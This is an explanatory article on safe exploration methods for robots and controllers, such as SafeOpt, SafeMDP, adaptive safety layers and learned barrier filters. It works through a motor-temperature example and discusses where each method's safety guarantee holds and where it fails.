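Within the certified set, SafeOpt identifies the settings that might be the best and those that might certify new settings if measured. It tests the most uncertain of these, updates the model and repeats. If the confidence bounds are valid, then with a chosen probability, such as 99%, the algorithm never tests an unsafe setting and gets close to the best one it can safely reach.

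That may not be the best safe setting. Suppose a robot overheats at speeds between 1.9 and 2.3 m/s but runs cool at 2.5 m/s, where a different gait suits it better. SafeOpt would never cross the hot range to reach 2.5 m/s.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to handle several limits at once when tuning robots. It makes the same two assumptions, a safe start and a bound on how fast each limited quantity can change.

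### An example with a motor limit of 80 °C

Suppose a walking robot's motors must stay below 80 °C. In each trial the robot starts cool and walks at a constant speed for an hour in the same room, and a sensor accurate to within 2 °C measures the hottest motor at the end. The engineers know that the final temperature rises by at most 40 °C for each extra metre per second of walking speed.

At 1.0 m/s the reading is 60 °C, so the motor is at most 62 °C. That is at least 18 °C below the limit, and 18 / 40 = 0.45, so speeds up to 1.45 m/s are safe. The robot then walks at 1.45 m/s, and the reading is 70 °C. The true temperature is at most 72 °C, which leaves 8 °C, or another 0.2 m/s, so the robot may now walk at up to 1.65 m/s.

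If the temperature keeps rising along the same straight line, the next trials go as follows:

| Speed tested | Reading | Highest possible temperature | New certified speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m/s | 60 °C | 62 °C | 1.45 m/s |
| 1.45 m/s | 70 °C | 72 °C | 1.65 m/s |
| 1.65 m/s | 74.4 °C | 76.4 °C | 1.74 m/s |
| 1.74 m/s | 76.4 °C | 78.4 °C | 1.78 m/s |

The steps get smaller as the robot approaches the limit. On this line the motor would reach 80 °C at 1.9 m/s, but the certified speed never passes 1.81 m/s, because the sensor reads 78 °C there and its error could account for the remaining 2 °C. A more accurate sensor would close most of the gap between the two speeds.

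### When the assumed slope is wrong

Every entry in the table after the first reading depends on the figure of 40 °C per m/s. Suppose the temperature actually rises by 60 °C per m/s just above the first test speed. The engineers would still certify 1.45 m/s, but at that speed the motor would reach 60 + 60 × 0.45 = 87 °C. With the correct slope, they would have certified only 1.3 m/s. The robot would exceed its limit on the second trial, and the engineers could not have predicted this from the first reading.

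A very high slope bound is safer but slows the search. At 120 °C per m/s, the first reading certifies only 1.15 m/s.

The agent cannot find the slope bound by itself either. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that estimating it takes measurements, which must be safe before the bound is known. In the example, the two readings at 1.0 and 1.45 m/s give an average slope of 22 °C per m/s, but the curve may be much steeper at higher speeds because motor heat grows with the square of the torque. The bound has to come from elsewhere, such as physics or, as *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests, a detailed simulation.

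The confidence bounds can fail too. A valid β depends on a measure of the unknown function's smoothness, which engineers can rarely work out. Fiedler and colleagues found that published implementations had set β to values such as 2, 3 or 4, which gives up the theoretical guarantee. With β = 2, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times from random safe starting points on a randomly generated function whose slope bound they knew. SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs.

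Their alternative, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, certifies settings using only the slope bound and a maximum sensor error, as in the 80 °C example. The Gaussian process only chooses which certified setting to test next, so a badly tuned model can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. The guarantee is absolute if both bounds are correct.

The certificate becomes probabilistic if the sensor's error has no maximum. Suppose ±2 °C is a 95% interval, so about one reading in 40 is more than 2 °C too low. Over five independent readings, the chance of at least one such error is about 12%. Not every such error would lead to a violation, but the certificate no longer rules out a violation.

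### Exploring a map instead of a setting

SafeOpt can jump from one setting to any other because each trial starts afresh, but a robot exploring a building has to drive through the places in between and may not be able to get back.

Turchetta and colleagues extended the method to Markov decision processes for this reason. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the robot visit a new state only if it meets three conditions:

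1. The confidence bounds and the slope bound certify the state as safe.
2. The robot can reach it from the states it has already cleared.
3. From there, the robot can return to the cleared states without leaving the certified ones.

For example, a crater may have a level floor and a slope gentle enough for a rover to drive down but not to climb back up. The first two conditions would let the rover drive in, but the third keeps it out until it has certified another way up.

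The algorithm picks the most uncertain state among those that could enlarge the set certified as safe, sends the agent there by the shortest safe path and takes a measurement. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, without breaking the limit or getting stuck. They demonstrate the algorithm with a simulated rover on terrain models.

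The proof assumes that the robot knows exactly where each action leads and is uncertain only about whether the destination is safe. This assumption suits a slow rover with a good map better than a robot whose wheels may slip.

### Unknown limits that apply at every step

Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, allow actions with random outcomes. At every step h of every episode, the transition from state s through action a to the next state s′ has to satisfy

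$$c_h(s, a, s') \le \bar c$$

The agent knows the threshold c̄ but not the function c_h or the transition probabilities. After each step, it gets only a noisy reading of c_h. The limit is hard in the full sense because it also applies during training.

The result depends on three main assumptions. First, the agent knows one safe way to act through a whole episode, and knows the safety value of acting that way at each step. Without that knowledge, it could not get through the first episode safely.

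Second, the agent knows which next states are possible after each action, but not how likely each one is. If it overlooked a possible unsafe state, it could end up there. If it wrongly believed that an unsafe state was possible, it might avoid the best action forever.

The third assumption is that the transition probabilities and the safety values are weighted sums of known features with unknown weights. The agent can then use each measurement to learn about every state with similar features. The slope bound serves the same purpose in SafeOpt.

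The agent starts by repeating the known safe behaviour to collect data. It then estimates the safety of other transitions and adds a margin for uncertainty. Working backwards from the last step, it keeps only actions whose possible next states all appear safe and have a safe way to continue. Among the remaining actions, it favours transitions it is uncertain about, including those that would give it more information about earlier or later steps.

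Shi and colleagues prove that the total reward lost over K episodes, compared with the best safe policy, grows no faster than

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\,H^3\sqrt{d\,K}}{\Delta_c}\right)$$

where d is the number of features, H is the length of an episode, Δ_c is a safety-related parameter and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Four times as many episodes roughly double the bound on the total loss, so the bound on the average loss per episode halves. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a dependence on Δ_c.

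The paper describes the algorithm as safe at each step. The margin comes from noisy readings whose error has no fixed maximum, so this guarantee is best treated as probabilistic. It also does not carry over to a neural network controlling a walking robot, because nobody can write down a short list of features that makes the third assumption true in that case.

### Tuning a real motor

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested safe exploration on a physical motor. Its method, SafeCtrlBO, tuned the six gains of a conventional controller, two for the motor's speed and four for its currents. SafeCtrlBO chose one set of gains for each trial and did not choose individual commands.

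SafeCtrlBO models the effect of the gains as a sum of simpler effects, which lets it learn from fewer trials. To enlarge the certified set, it tests the most uncertain gains near its edge. Choosing gains this way took about 28 seconds of computing time per trial, compared with about 48 seconds for SafeOpt's method.

In five runs of 100 trials, SafeCtrlBO recorded 39 threshold violations. Wang and colleagues had set three thresholds:

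| Threshold | Purpose | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Performance score | Avoid slow responses and overshoot | Most of the 39 |
| Steady-state error | Keep the final speed close to the target | A smaller number |
| Energy of the control signal | Protect the hardware from excessive current | None |

The first two are soft limits that steer the search away from useless gains, and breaking them does not damage the motor. Only the third is a hard limit, and the method never broke it in 500 trials. The best gains reduced the overshoot from 11.8 to 0.96 radians per second.

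The 39 violations still matter because SafeCtrlBO used the same kind of confidence bound for all three thresholds. They average nearly eight per run, so the bounds for the soft thresholds were often too optimistic. The energy limit may have held because the good gains were well inside it. This limit restricts a sum of squared signals, so it does not by itself cap the current at each instant.

Most violations occurred while the method was testing the edge of its certified set. Wang and colleagues describe the guarantee as highly probable rather than absolute. They recommend separate protection, such as physical interlocks and emergency shutdown. For motor drives, they advise keeping current and voltage limits hard.

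### A safety layer that improves with data

Sometimes the limit is clear but the equation used to check it is inaccurate. In *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning*, Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues (2023) returned to their simulated energy site, where heat production has to match demand. Their original equations predicted output with an average error of 0.9% of its range for the boiler, 3.6% for the heat pump and 4.2% for the heat store.

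They split each constraint function into a known part and a correction,

$$c(s,a) = \bar c(s,a) + \hat c(s,a)$$

and trained neural networks to learn the correction as data came in. The layer projects the agent's action according to the current equations, but if the nearest allowed action is too far away, it switches to the fallback rules instead. With the fallback, an untrained agent reached 92% of the benchmark's performance, compared with 86% for projection alone.

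The table compares the layer with and without learned corrections after ten simulated years of training. Performance is again relative to an agent without a safety layer.

| Safety layer | Performance | Heat mismatch | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection only, fixed equations | 103.4% | 2.3% | 0.29 s |
| Projection and fallback, fixed equations | 103.2% | 2.4% | 0.26 s |
| Projection and fallback, learned corrections | 104.9% | 2.5% | 1.94 s |

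More accurate learned equations made the agent more profitable but did not reduce the heat mismatch. Ceusters and colleagues explain that producing less heat saves money, so the agent pushes the site to the edge of what the layer allows and exploits any remaining error.

They describe the method as guaranteeing hard constraints. The guarantee applies to the equations inside the layer, so it holds at the site only to the extent that those equations match the site. The mismatch was small, but it was observed in simulation.

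### Filters learned from recordings

If no equations for the machine exist, engineers can try to learn the whole filter from recordings. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) learns a control barrier function this way, without new trials on the machine. Engineers must still specify the limit, but the method learns from the recordings which permitted states lead to a violation later.

Let ℓ(x) be negative when state x breaks the limit. The barrier value B then follows the same idea as reachability analysis, with the signs reversed:

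$$B(x_t) = \min\bigl\{\ell(x_t),\; \max_{u} B(x_{t+1})\bigr\}$$

The recordings contain only a few commands for each state, so taking the maximum over all commands u means relying on a neural network's estimates for commands that were never recorded, and the network may wrongly rate a dangerous one as safe. Tayal and colleagues therefore use only recorded commands but give more weight to those with good outcomes. With a weight setting of 0.9, for example, an error that puts the barrier too low counts nine times as much as one that puts it too high. The result approaches the best outcome in the data.

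To correct commands during operation, the filter also needs to predict how they change the state, so the researchers train a second network to do this. On a simulated vehicle avoiding an obstacle, a policy that imitated the recordings was safe in 48.9% of episodes. The learned filter raised this to 98.3%, and replacing the second network with the vehicle's true equations raised it to 99.5%. When the researchers used learned dynamics to train the barrier itself, the figure fell to 94.6%.

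Tayal and colleagues also tested the filter on the speed limits in Safety-Gymnasium, with 500 starting states for each of five robots. It had the fewest violations of the methods they compared, but its violation rate was still slightly above zero. They say the guarantees "remain empirical" because of errors in both networks.

### Filters trained on a learned model

Recordings cover only what the machine has already done. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* lets the agent move beyond that recorded behavior in stages. It trains several neural networks to predict the machine's next state and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the prediction is unreliable. The safety filter must then keep the machine away from both failures and situations where the networks disagree.

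The filter is trained by reinforcement learning inside this learned model, where failures do no damage. It receives a reward of 1 for each step in the safe and familiar region. Leaving that region ends the run with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), the same size as the termination penalty for the simulated motor. The control policy then collects new data on the actual machine with the finished filter in place. Training the networks on these data expands the familiar region, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

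The method requires engineers to supply a definition of failure and some initial data, but not equations for the machine or a known set of safe states.

In simulation, the method reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with three other methods, one of them Lagrangian. On a cart that had to balance a pole while moving to a target near its limits, each training run had at most one failure. These figures exclude failures while collecting the initial data. On a two-legged walker with 17 state variables, the familiar region grew less and performance stagnated. An agent without safety mechanisms earned more reward on both tasks.

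The filter is designed to keep the probability of failure low over a limited time. Its safety has been observed, but nobody has proved that the trained networks meet this goal. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction.

### When the data contain no violations

Careful operators produce recordings with few or no violations, which leaves a filter with little to learn from. They may also stop a robot just before it hits something. The last recorded state then looks safe, although only the operator prevented the collision.

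Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, fill this gap with a plain-language description of the limit. A large language model, instructed to be stricter than the description, turns it into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. A learned model of the machine then simulates what could happen after each recorded state, including the collisions that the operators prevented.

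The researchers check the program against the data. If they have examples of violations (at most 100), the program must recognise all of them. It must also label a reasonable share of the safe recordings as unsafe, since it should be strict without forbidding everything. If it fails, the language model gets feedback and tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, the researchers use the best version, even if it has not passed.

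The theory assumes that the learned model's error is bounded. The method reduced violations in simulated tests, so the evidence for its safety is again empirical. Its safety also depends on whether the program captures the description's intended meaning.

### Inferring the limit from demonstrations

If nobody can describe the limit, demonstrations may still reveal something about it. The cautious approach is to allow only what the demonstrators did. If an expert drove the robot at up to 1.4 m/s and never broke the limit, 1.4 m/s was safe in those conditions, but the true limit could be 1.5 or 3 m/s. Ma, Jin and colleagues set the joint limits in *ActSafeGuard* this way.

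Separate ranges for each quantity can still permit combinations that nobody demonstrated. An expert may have driven at 1.4 m/s along straight corridors and turned sharply at 0.5 m/s. The ranges for speed and turning would then allow a sharp turn at 1.4 m/s, which could tip the robot over.

Inverse constraint learning tries to infer more, from what the demonstrators avoided. It assumes that they were trying to maximise a known reward and looks for a limit that would explain why they passed up some of it. A common model gives each allowed route τ, with total reward R(τ), the probability

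$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau' \text{ allowed}} e^{R(\tau')}}$$

Suppose a short route is worth 10 points and a long one 8. If both are allowed, a demonstrator takes the long route with probability 0.12, so the chance that ten independent demonstrators all take it is less than one in a billion. If a limit forbids the short route, all ten are certain to take the long one. Ten demonstrations of the long route are therefore strong evidence for a limit.

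The evidence for a limit is only as reliable as the assumed reward. If the demonstrators preferred the long route because it was quieter, the method infers a limit that does not exist. It can also miss a real limit, which is more dangerous. For example, it cannot infer a speed limit of 2 m/s from demonstrations by people who had no reason to exceed 1.4 m/s.

An inferred limit is therefore at best probable, and only if the model of the demonstrators is right. Even the cautious range is guaranteed to be safe only if the demonstrators kept the limit, the conditions have not changed, and the robot does not combine speeds and turns in ways they never tried. If all of this holds, the cautious range can provide the safe start that SafeOpt needs. The robot can begin at 1.4 m/s and go faster only as its own measurements show that higher speeds are safe.
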